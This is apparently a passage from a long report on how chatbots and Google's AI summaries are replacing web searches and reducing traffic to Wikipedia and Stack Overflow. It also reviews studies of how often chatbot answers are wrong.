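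In November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that its volume of "search-like queries" was about a fifth of Google's (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). It leaves out tasks such as defining a term or giving simple instructions, according to *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in The Verge. Fry did not say where the Google figure came from, and OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal).

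This way of counting could understate replacement, because people often used to look up definitions and simple instructions on Google. If the man with the headache asks ChatGPT about ibuprofen and warfarin, his question counts when ChatGPT searches the web but not when it answers from training, although he has skipped Google either way. The count also depends on how readily OpenAI makes ChatGPT search the web, so it could rise even if people asked the same questions.

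If ChatGPT gets a fifth as many queries as Google, there would be 20 on ChatGPT for every 100 on Google, or one in six of the combined total. Some of those 20 would otherwise have gone to Google, but others are questions that people would never have searched for, so the figure doesn't show that Google has lost a fifth of its searches. ChatGPT probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing to search the web, according to 凤凰网, so many of these questions may still reach a search engine.

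Other estimates are lower. PPC Land cites one from February 2026 that put ChatGPT at 12% of Google's query volume and found that it sent websites about 190 times less traffic than Google did. The methods behind this estimate and OpenAI's may differ, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT's share grew from 12% to 20% in nine months. The Comscore data up to July 2025 include about one ChatGPT session for every 150 Google queries. Those data are older than OpenAI's figure, cover only American computers, miss most use without an account and count a whole conversation as one session. ChatGPT has also grown quickly since then, and Fry said that it had gained 200 million users in the previous two months. Even so, OpenAI's ratio is about 30 times Comscore's, so it would be unwise to quote either without saying what it counts.

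### What browsing records miss

The Comscore results in all three studies come from computers in the United States. Someone who moves their searches from a laptop to a phone will seem to search less, which exaggerates how much chatbots have replaced search engines. The results could also understate replacement, because some of the households that "had not yet adopted" a chatbot may already have been using one on a phone. People who go online only by phone are missing from the results.

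The studies also leave out people who are rarely online. Padilla and colleagues included only people who browsed on at least four days in every month of a year, and Shi and colleagues required at least four page visits a month. These rules make it easier to follow the same people over time, but they probably exclude many people with the weakest digital skills.

The Comscore logs don't include what people asked their chatbots, so researchers can't tell whether a particular question to ChatGPT replaced a search. They infer replacement from the timing. Someone who reads an AI summary on Google without opening a web page still counts as having searched, so the move from web pages to generated answers could be larger than these studies suggest.

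None of the three teams compared people by digital skill, so their results can't show whether people with low digital literacy give up searching faster or more slowly than everyone else. The 36% fall among light searchers doesn't show this either, because the number of searches a household runs may not reflect its members' digital skill. A household may run few searches because its members use their phones, have little they want to look up or go straight to sites they already know. Someone who struggles to find the right page might search repeatedly and land in the group above 18.5 searches a week.

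## AI summaries, Wikipedia and other reference sites

Google users can switch from web pages to generated answers without opening a chatbot, by reading the AI summary above the links. Search counts don't capture this change, but visits to other websites do. People click through to outside sites over a third less often when a summary appears. Summaries have probably reduced Wikipedia's readership modestly, while activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

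### An experiment that removed the summaries

Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the adults' Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of the searches that had one.

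This comparison can't show how much of the gap the summaries caused, because Google decides which searches get one. Someone who types "how many grams in an ounce" may only need a number from the results page, whereas someone who types their bank's name wants to go to its website. The first search is more likely to produce a summary, but it would be less likely to lead to a click even without one.

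In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by removing summaries for randomly chosen people. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension also deleted any summary Google produced and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 people saw Google's results as usual. More than 95% of people in each group either noticed no change or weren't sure.

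| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, when Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click to an outside site | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, when Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

When a summary appeared, it reduced clicks to outside sites by about 38%. The count excludes advertisements but includes links inside the summary, so those links didn't make up for the clicks lost further down the page. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches, so the fall across all searches was smaller, at roughly 19%. The small difference in the third row is not statistically significant, which is reassuring because the extension changed nothing on those pages.

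The two groups ran about the same number of searches, so people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Nearly all of the drop in clicks came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Summaries lower down made no difference to clicks, though Google may place them lower for questions where people want a website anyway.

Even with the summaries hidden, more than half of these searches led to no outside website. Search engines were already answering many questions on the results page, or people were giving up or rewording their query.

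At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries take visits away from websites without measurably improving the experience of searching. They may be right, but the ratings are a crude measure, because people who hadn't noticed a change had little reason to rate Google differently, and the survey didn't check whether they had found correct answers.

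People over 37 and people comfortable using AI tools relied more on the summaries. A summary reduced clicks by about 0.32 per search among people over 37, compared with 0.18 among younger people. The reduction was about 0.28 among people comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. Neither age nor comfort with AI tools is a measure of digital skill, and a person can be comfortable with a tool they understand poorly. The experiment also excluded anyone who had visited fewer than 25 websites in the previous 20 days, so it probably had few participants with very weak digital skills.

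The extension sent a third group, of 295 people, to Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of search. Those who kept using it clicked on 0.36 outside links per search and rated their satisfaction at about 3 out of 5. Many others uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory. Still, people accepted generated answers above the links far more readily than ones that replaced them.

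### How far Wikipedia's readership has fallen

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) notes that the foundation blamed generative AI, including AI summaries. The foundation also blamed social media, where younger people increasingly look for information in videos.

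The Foundation found the 8% fall when it recounted its traffic from March to August 2025 with an improved bot detection system. Around May, its staff had noticed an unusual amount of apparently human traffic, most of it from Brazil. Much of it turned out to come from bots designed to pass as people, so the staff improved the system.

The 8% estimate therefore depends on how well the Foundation can tell people from bots. If disguised bots also inflated the 2024 figures and the staff didn't remove them, the true fall is smaller. If the new system still misses many bots in 2025, the true fall is larger. In *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, suspects that the human audience is smaller than the charts show.

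*Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a New York Times article, gives a similar later figure, with human page views of the English edition 8% lower in late 2025 than a year earlier. The Foundation aims to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December 2026, according to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026). This target suggests that the Foundation expects to keep losing readers.

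Wikipedia's readership also started falling before ChatGPT. Henner calculates that annual page views across Wikimedia's sites fell by 9%, from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%. Page views jumped during the pandemic but were declining again by 2022. He thinks the deeper cause is that younger people scroll through short pieces of content instead of reading articles, and that AI has only sped up the decline. The early start of the decline shows that something other than chatbots contributed to it, but not that social video did.

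Other websites are losing visits too. The research firm SparkToro estimates that visits to the million largest sites fell by 12.2% between 2022 and 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*). Possible reasons include mobile apps, AI answers and unusually heavy browsing during the pandemic, which would have inflated the 2022 figure.

### Separating AI from other causes

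Researchers can't tell from a fall in total page views which of these causes matters most. They need a comparison in which AI changed for only some readers, while everything else, including TikTok, changed in the same way for both groups.

A team at King's College London compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia, six in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT and six in languages whose speakers could not. The team found that page views did not fall after ChatGPT's launch, but grew more slowly where ChatGPT was available (King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025)). The university presents this as good news for Wikipedia, and it is evidence against a collapse. But slower growth is also consistent with ChatGPT partly replacing Wikipedia while the site's audience was otherwise growing. The countries without ChatGPT also differ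 from the others in many ways, so the difference in growth may have other causes.

Browsing records from the same early period also suggest a small effect. Padilla and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, found no significant change in visits to Wikipedia after people took up a chatbot. The average may hide losses for particular articles. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues of popular articles created shortly before ChatGPT's launch. The articles most similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more readers than the others.

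AI summaries were a bigger threat to Wikipedia than early chatbots because they appear in search results, which is where most of its readers come from. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come from Google. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite lower industry estimates of 70% to 80% for all search engines.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated the effect of AI summaries on search visits to Wikipedia by comparing the same articles in different languages. Google began showing the summaries to everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not show them by default in Germany or France that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. If summaries draw readers away, English articles should have lost more visits from search than their German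 and French versions over the rest of 2024.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. From December 2023 to April 2024, the average English article got 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December 2024 it got 3,559, a fall of 16%. The average for the German versions fell 11%, from 624 to 557. If the English articles had followed the German trend, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits a month, 5.45% more than they did. The same comparison with French gives a shortfall of 4.82%. Using the average of the two shortfalls, the researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

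About two thirds of the raw fall in English also happened in German, where Google wasn't yet showing AI summaries by default. A comparison of English Wikipedia alone before and after May 2024 would therefore have given a loss three times the researchers' estimate. Some of the shared fall may be seasonal, since the two periods cover different months.

Social video is an unlikely explanation for the remaining 5%. TikTok was popular in Germany and France too, and it would have had to draw English readers away from search unusually quickly from May 2024. ChatGPT is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because OpenAI released a better model to free users in the same week that Google launched its summaries. The release was worldwide, so the comparison should remove most of its effect, but not all of it if English speakers adopted the new model faster. Agarwal and Sen note that this kind of study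 can't fully rule out the effects of other events at the same time.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan checked how much such events could matter. The estimated fall remains distinguishable from zero if any unrelated shift between English and German after May was at most 40% as large as the biggest shift before it. For French the limit is 35%. These limits give the result some protection, but not a wide margin. The result is also supported by a test that treats March as the launch date and finds no effect. A comparison with Japanese gives a much larger fall of 16.5%, using only data from before August 2024, when Google launched summaries in Japan. They take this as support only for the direction of the effect, because Japanese readers differ more from English ones and the period is so short. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About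 AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026).

The 5% loss seems compatible with the 38% fall in clicks in the experiment, because the 5% averages over many visits that no summary could have affected. Suppose that 40% of English Wikipedia's search visits come from the United States, that Google shows a summary on between 18% and 42% of searches there, and that each summary cuts clicks by 38%. Total search visits would then fall by about 3% to 6%. This is only a rough check, since the inputs come from different years.

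Google has since extended its summaries to many more countries, including Germany, so the 5% estimate for 2024 is probably too low for today. The estimate also can't be subtracted from the Foundation's 8% to find the share due to social video. The 8% covers a later period and counts all page views, including views from people following links between articles, while the 5% counts only arrivals from search engines.

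### Why Stack Overflow lost its users first

On Stack Overflow, a programmer posts a question, such as why a piece of code produces an error, and volunteers reply. Other users vote on the replies, and the page stays online for anyone with the same problem. Before ChatGPT, many programmers found these pages through Google.

In a 2024 paper, Burtch, Lee and Chen compared Stack Overflow with programming communities on Reddit, a large discussion site. After ChatGPT's launch, visits and new questions fell at Stack Overflow, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well, but activity in the Reddit communities did not decline. If programmers had had less to ask about that winter, for example because technology companies were laying people off, activity should have fallen on Reddit too.

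Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs instead compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese question-and-answer sites for programmers, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then much worse at. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months. Some users of the comparison sites must have had access to ChatGPT too, so the true effect may be larger.

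Padilla and colleagues found in individuals' browsing records that people visited Stack Overflow less after they started using a chatbot, although only 287 people in the panel had used the site enough to include. Visits to education websites also fell, while visits to Reddit, like those to Wikipedia, did not change significantly. Three studies using different methods have therefore found declines at Stack Overflow, which makes it a much clearer case of replacement than Wikipedia.

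The likely reason is that chatbots make it easier to get an answer. Someone with a new question there had to post it publicly and wait for a stranger to reply, perhaps with a complaint that the question was badly put. A chatbot replies in seconds, can work with the person's own code and lets them try again. Programmers can also often catch a wrong answer by running the suggested code, but someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin can't safely test the answer that way.

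The first chatbots were less of a threat to Wikipedia. Its articles were already free and instant, so a chatbot saved readers little time. Many people also go there to read about something in the news, which most chatbots in 2023 couldn't look up. According to Seets and colleagues, 46% of the articles that topped the English edition's monthly rankings since 2015 were about prominent people, 31% were about films or television and 14% were about events. These rankings are only weak evidence of why people read Wikipedia, since one top article a month is a tiny part of its traffic. Chatbots with web search have since removed much of Wikipedia's advantage.

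Reddit offers contact with other people, which a chatbot can't easily supply. Someone who asks how others coped with redundancy may want company as much as information. Burtch, Lee and Chen also suggest that social ties protected Reddit. Google's summaries may even have helped it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that more people commented in Reddit communities after exposure to the summaries. They think this may be because the summaries often link to Reddit, which did not usually rank near the top of ordinary results. Wikipedia had less to gain from being cited, because it already ranked high.

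### What chatbots still need from volunteers

Chatbots have replaced some visits to these sites, but they haven't replaced the work of the people who write for them. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, and AI search systems look up its articles to answer questions. When someone asks a chatbot about a headache and gets a good answer, some of it may well come from an article that volunteers wrote and still maintain.

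The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 5 billion people come across Wikipedia's content, including in search results and chatbot answers, while about 1.5 billion read it on Wikimedia's own sites each month. The first number is more assumed than measured, because the foundation took 90% of all internet users on the grounds that most people use search engines. Still, it is plausible that Wikipedia is reaching more people than ever while fewer of them visit it.

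Visits matter because Wikipedia finds its donors and editors among its readers. The Foundation counts about 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. If both fell in proportion to readership, losing a million readers would mean about 5,100 fewer donors and 180 fewer editors. The real loss would probably be smaller, since someone who only wanted a date and got it from Google was unlikely to start editing anyway.

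Bots also add to the costs. Web crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors produced more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Seets and colleagues. The Foundation has begun to limit scraping, but it can stop only about 30% of abusive requests. Through a subsidiary, Wikimedia Enterprise, it also sells faster bulk access to its data to AI companies and other large customers, including Amazon and Microsoft. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* reports that the subsidiary's revenue more than doubled to $8.3 million in 2025, against a Foundation budget of $208.6 million. That revenue covers about 4% of the budget, and donations cover most of the rest.

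There is little evidence so far that AI is driving Wikipedia's editors away. Henner reports that new registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, but ChatGPT didn't exist for most of that time. The number of edits rose by 37% over the same period, so the drop in newcomers has not yet led to less editing, although it leaves Wikipedia more dependent on its experienced volunteers. Lyu and colleagues found weaker evidence of a fall in editing than of a fall in readership.

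On Stack Overflow, by contrast, researchers have measured a fall in contributions and tied it to ChatGPT, but they disagree about who stopped contributing. Burtch, Lee and Chen found that the fall was concentrated among newer users, which might mean the site mostly lost beginners' questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls among experienced and inexperienced users and no significant change in the quality of posts. If they are right, the site lost useful material as well as repetitive questions.

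Many people fear a vicious circle in which generated answers reduce visits, fewer visitors become contributors, and chatbots then have less good text to learn from and retrieve. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that Wikipedia's volunteers contribute more when they have more readers, but they did not measure whether the loss of search visits reduced editing. The first two steps have happened on Stack Overflow, though mostly because people had less need to ask questions. The third is still only a forecast, and developers might prevent it by paying for expert-written text or using other sources. That would be easier for programming, where software can test an answer, than for a new drug warning or a local election, which somebody has to find out about and write down.

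## How often chatbot answers are wrong

Chatbots' error rates in recent tests range from about 3% to more than 50%. The lowest rates were for the best models of late 2026 on questions that people find easy, and the highest were for Chinese chatbots on questions about pro-China propaganda. In October 2026, 14% of chatbot answers to practical questions about voting in the United States were wrong or outdated. Chatbots have improved on several measures since 2023, but not all. In one test, they did better than a page of search results.

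### Six kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a false statement. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked about travellers' rights, Copilot wrongly said that people always get a full refund if an airline cancels or delays their flight.

Other answers are outdated because a rule or figure has changed since someone wrote the text that the chatbot learned from or retrieved. For example, a chatbot might give last year's benefit rate as the current one. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes this as a recurring weakness. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand.

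Full Fact also found omissions. Many rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several chatbots gave the rule for one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere. The same answer could therefore be correct for a reader in England but wrong for a reader in Scotland.

A chatbot can also name a source that doesn't exist. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a Meta AI answer that attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to a report in the magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine, and Meta AI repeated the propagandists' invented source.

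In other cases the source is real but doesn't support the claim. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, made before the match took place. Google's AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several pages, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

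A chatbot can also accept a false premise in the question. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek answered that more than a third of the population had, and cited Russian state media. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about a similar petition in English, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

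### Why there is no single error rate

Test results depend heavily on what the testers count as an error. For the NPR test, the researchers took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots, all with web access, and collected 180 answers.

About three quarters of the answers clearly debunked the story, so by a strict standard the error rate was about 25%. But *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12 answers, or 7%, failed to challenge the story at all. The rest of that 25% were muddled. Meta AI's answer about the soldiers, for instance, repeated the claim at the start and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that no government had confirmed it. A reader who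 stopped after two paragraphs would have been misinformed, which is a good reason to prefer the 25% figure.

Testers also have to decide how to count refusals. NewsGuard's regular audit of chatbots on controversial news topics found false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. So about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 contained false claims. If the questions they used to decline were no harder than the others, about half of the rise came from answering more questions, and the rest came from a higher rate of false claims in their answers.

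How often chatbots are wrong also depends on the subject. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had covered. Test designers can also choose hard questions on purpose. Even the best models of December 2025 got about a third of answers wrong on FACTS, a Google test of factual accuracy, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025).

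Answers also vary by chatbot and by the language of the question. In a NewsGuard test of ten pro-China claims in August 2026, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). NPR cites a study in Nature which found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

Web access usually helps, especially with recent events, but it also exposes a chatbot to unreliable pages. In the NPR test, state-aligned websites appeared more often among the sources of Claude's failed answers than of its successful ones.

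### Answers about the news

The largest study of chatbots' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Journalists then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, according to DW. The main results cover 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

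The journalists judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, and whether it separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* is therefore misleading if readers take "error" to mean a false statement, for which 20% is the better figure.

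Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. ASIS International reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had serious sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

The BBC had run a smaller study several months earlier, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. That figure is not comparable with the 45%, because the second study covered many more broadcasters. When the EBU and BBC compared only answers to the BBC's own questions, the share fell from 51% to 37%, a large improvement in such a short time.

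These figures describe rather old products. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the October 2025 results. Later models may do considerably better, or not much better if they have only become more willing to answer.

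### Answers about voting

A more recent test asked seven chatbots about voting logistics, where most questions have a definite answer. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, published that month, reports that 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated.

Error rates varied widely around this average. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If the testers asked every chatbot the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft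 said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

Claude's result is a reason not to judge a model's reliability on a particular subject by its general ability. Anthropic's models were among the strongest available at the time, but ability at programming or mathematics doesn't help a chatbot that has the wrong deadline for a particular state. Making the chatbot look up the official page may be enough to fix this.

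### Right once, wrong the next time

Most tests ask each question once, which can hide unreliable answers. Google researchers addressed this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. They based the questions on ones that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%.

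A fall of that size is less surprising than it looks. If a model gets 97% of its answers right and its mistakes are random, it will answer the same question correctly five times in a row about 86% of the time. (This is an illustration, not the exam's scoring rule.) The 96% to 98% figure is the relevant one for someone who asks a question once. The lower figure matters more to someone who asks similar questions every week, or to a government that wants all its citizens to get the same answer.

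Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers on the exam came from misreading images. People who only type questions would probably see fewer errors on similarly easy material, though many everyday questions are harder than those on the exam.

Full Fact saw the same inconsistency with civic questions. Most answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But in a few cases a chatbot's answers changed materially over the ten weeks, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. The ODI, a British open data institute, also found extremely high variance when it tested language models on questions about UK public services.

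Part of the inconsistency comes from the search step. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time and compared the pages each system used. The overlap between the two runs averaged 78% for ordinary Google results, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Trivial changes in wording, such as typing "what's" instead of "what is", also changed the sources of AI Overviews more than they changed ordinary results. When the sources changed more, the text of the answer usually did too.

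### How accurate Google's AI Overviews are

The largest 2026 test of AI Overviews measured whether the cited pages support the summaries' claims, not whether those claims are true. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April, split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The pages did not support 11% of the claims. They contradicted about 4% and did not address the other 7%, at least in the text the researchers' software could retrieve.

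An unsupported claim may still be true, and the page behind a supported one may be wrong. The 4% figure is probably the better indicator of outright error, but it isn't an error rate either.

Even so, the 11% of claims that are unsupported can affect a large share of summaries. Summaries appeared for 13.7% of the searches, or about 7,600, and contained an average of roughly 13 claims each. If unsupported claims were spread at random, nearly 80% of the summaries would contain at least one. They probably cluster in bad summaries, so the real share should be lower, but it must be well above 11% unless the clustering is extreme. Anyone quoting a figure like this should say whether it counts claims or whole answers.

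Searches phrased as questions produced an overview 65% of the time, compared with less than 10% for other searches. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may therefore see more generated answers, because they are more likely to type a full question.

The NPR test did check summaries for accuracy, but only on a narrow set of propaganda questions. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the false stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. The summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo combined failed more often than the ordinary links. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses still offered useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair, since few people search for these stories. The wide gap between Google and Bing also suggests that results for one company's summaries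 are a poor guide to another's.

Some answers are hard to classify as right or wrong. Grossman and colleagues asked Google 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened with yes or no, compared with 6% of Gemini's answers. A fact-checker might find nothing false in such an overview, though the EBU's journalists could have marked it down for presenting an opinion as fact.

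### Where generated answers get their information

AI search systems draw on different sources from ordinary search results, and from one another. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to five systems: ordinary Google search, AI Overviews, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, and GPT-4o-mini (an older OpenAI model) with and without web search. The table shows the kinds of site that three of these systems cited.

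| Share of sources | Google's ordinary links | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedias and reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27% |
| News outlets | about 2% | about 2% | 7% |
| Social media and forums | 13% | 9% | 0.1% |

Wikipedia was the most cited site in every column. Huang and colleagues also found that its share of the content in the generated summaries was larger than its share of the citations. By contrast, AI Overviews cited forums such as Reddit but used little of their content. A long list of sources can therefore make an answer seem to draw on more sources than it does.

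AI Overviews and ordinary search results shared 68% of their hundred most cited websites, but they often used different pages for the same question. Grossman and colleagues found that only 18% of the pages that either one used appeared in both.

Two studies disagree about whether the sources behind AI Overviews are worse than ordinary search results, though neither suggests that they are dramatically worse. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible than the links on the same results page. Grossman and colleagues found fewer government and university pages and, on questions about American politicians, slightly more sites with questionable credibility ratings (11.4%, against 10.6% for ordinary results). Only about half of the sites had a rating, and the two teams used different queries and credibility scales.

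Gemini did worse on the politicians, with 15% of its sources questionable. A plausible reason is that it never cited 21 popular publishers that often appeared in Google's other results, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature. All of them block the crawler that Google uses to gather material for Gemini. Publishers trying to protect their work may therefore leave the chatbot with poorer material.

A good source doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between a source's credibility and whether it supported the claim beside it. Some sources are also a poor choice for the question. When Which? asked about money, ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread on council tax reductions, and Google's AI Overview cited an Instagram reel on how many tax-free savings accounts a person can pay into. Google replied that the report seemed to rest on just 15 queries.

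Some of the sources chatbots cite are written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they checked. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

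The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 texts of known origin, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. A page written with AI can be accurate, but a reader may take a citation to it as independent support when another language model wrote the page and may have made the same mistake. In the same audit, about 12% of answers to health questions cited no sources.

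### Comparison with search results and encyclopaedias

NPR also applied its test to the first page of search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. It counted a page as a failure if all the relevant links repeated the false story. Eighteen of the 120 pages failed, or 15%, compared with 7% of chatbot answers.

The measure was lenient towards search because it counted a page with one accurate link among several false ones as a success, even though someone who opened a false link would still be misled. But the total for search also includes Yandex, a Russian engine, which may have raised it. The result supports using a chatbot to look into a suspicious claim about world events. It is less informative about questions on drug interactions or bus timetables, where the first few links are often official pages and nobody is running a propaganda campaign.

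Encyclopaedias are harder to compare, because a reader has to find the answer in an article and may misread it even if every sentence is correct. Every reader of a Wikipedia article also sees the same mistake until an editor corrects it for everyone, but a chatbot may give one person the wrong answer and the next person the right one, so neither has an obvious reason to report a problem.

### What has improved since 2023

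Citations seem to have improved most. Huang and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues found that the cited sources fully supported 51.5% of the statements from four AI search systems. The comparable figure for AI Overviews in 2026 is 89%. The two studies covered different products and questions and judged support differently, so the real gain may be somewhat smaller, but differences in method are unlikely to explain all of it.

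The BBC's comparison, in which the figure fell from 51% to 37%, is better evidence of progress because it used the same broadcaster and criteria both times, though it covers less than a year. NewsGuard's audit shows that progress can also reverse, since a more capable chatbot may give more wrong answers if it stops declining questions.

### Why rare errors can be harder to notice

Suppose a chatbot gets 14% of answers wrong. A person who asks it ten questions has a 78% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and will probably learn fairly soon that it makes mistakes. If the error rate is 1%, the person has to ask 69 questions for the chance to reach 50%.

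People also don't always notice when an answer is wrong. If they recognise one error in five, perhaps because they happen to know the subject, someone using the more accurate chatbot would notice a mistake about once in 500 answers. They could easily use it for months and conclude that it is always right. Checking would also seem pointless, because 99 checks in 100 would confirm the chatbot's answer.

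The more accurate chatbot still gives fewer wrong answers to the same number of questions. It could leave people with more false beliefs only if they trusted it much more readily, or asked it many more questions or riskier ones.

The wording of an answer gives readers little help in judging whether it is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without web search, 1.5% with it, and 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. They describe this as a loss of caution that leaves confident language in place, although words of certainty such as "always" also fell by half. The balance still shifted towards certainty. Some of the change may be justified, because there is less reason for an answer to be tentative when it draws on a relevant page. But readers who rely on hedging as a sign of doubt will see less of it.

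A chatbot's accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A man who takes warfarin may have had fifty good answers about recipes and football, but he can learn very little from them about whether the chatbot will be right about a rare combination of medicines.

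## How people judge whether an answer is right

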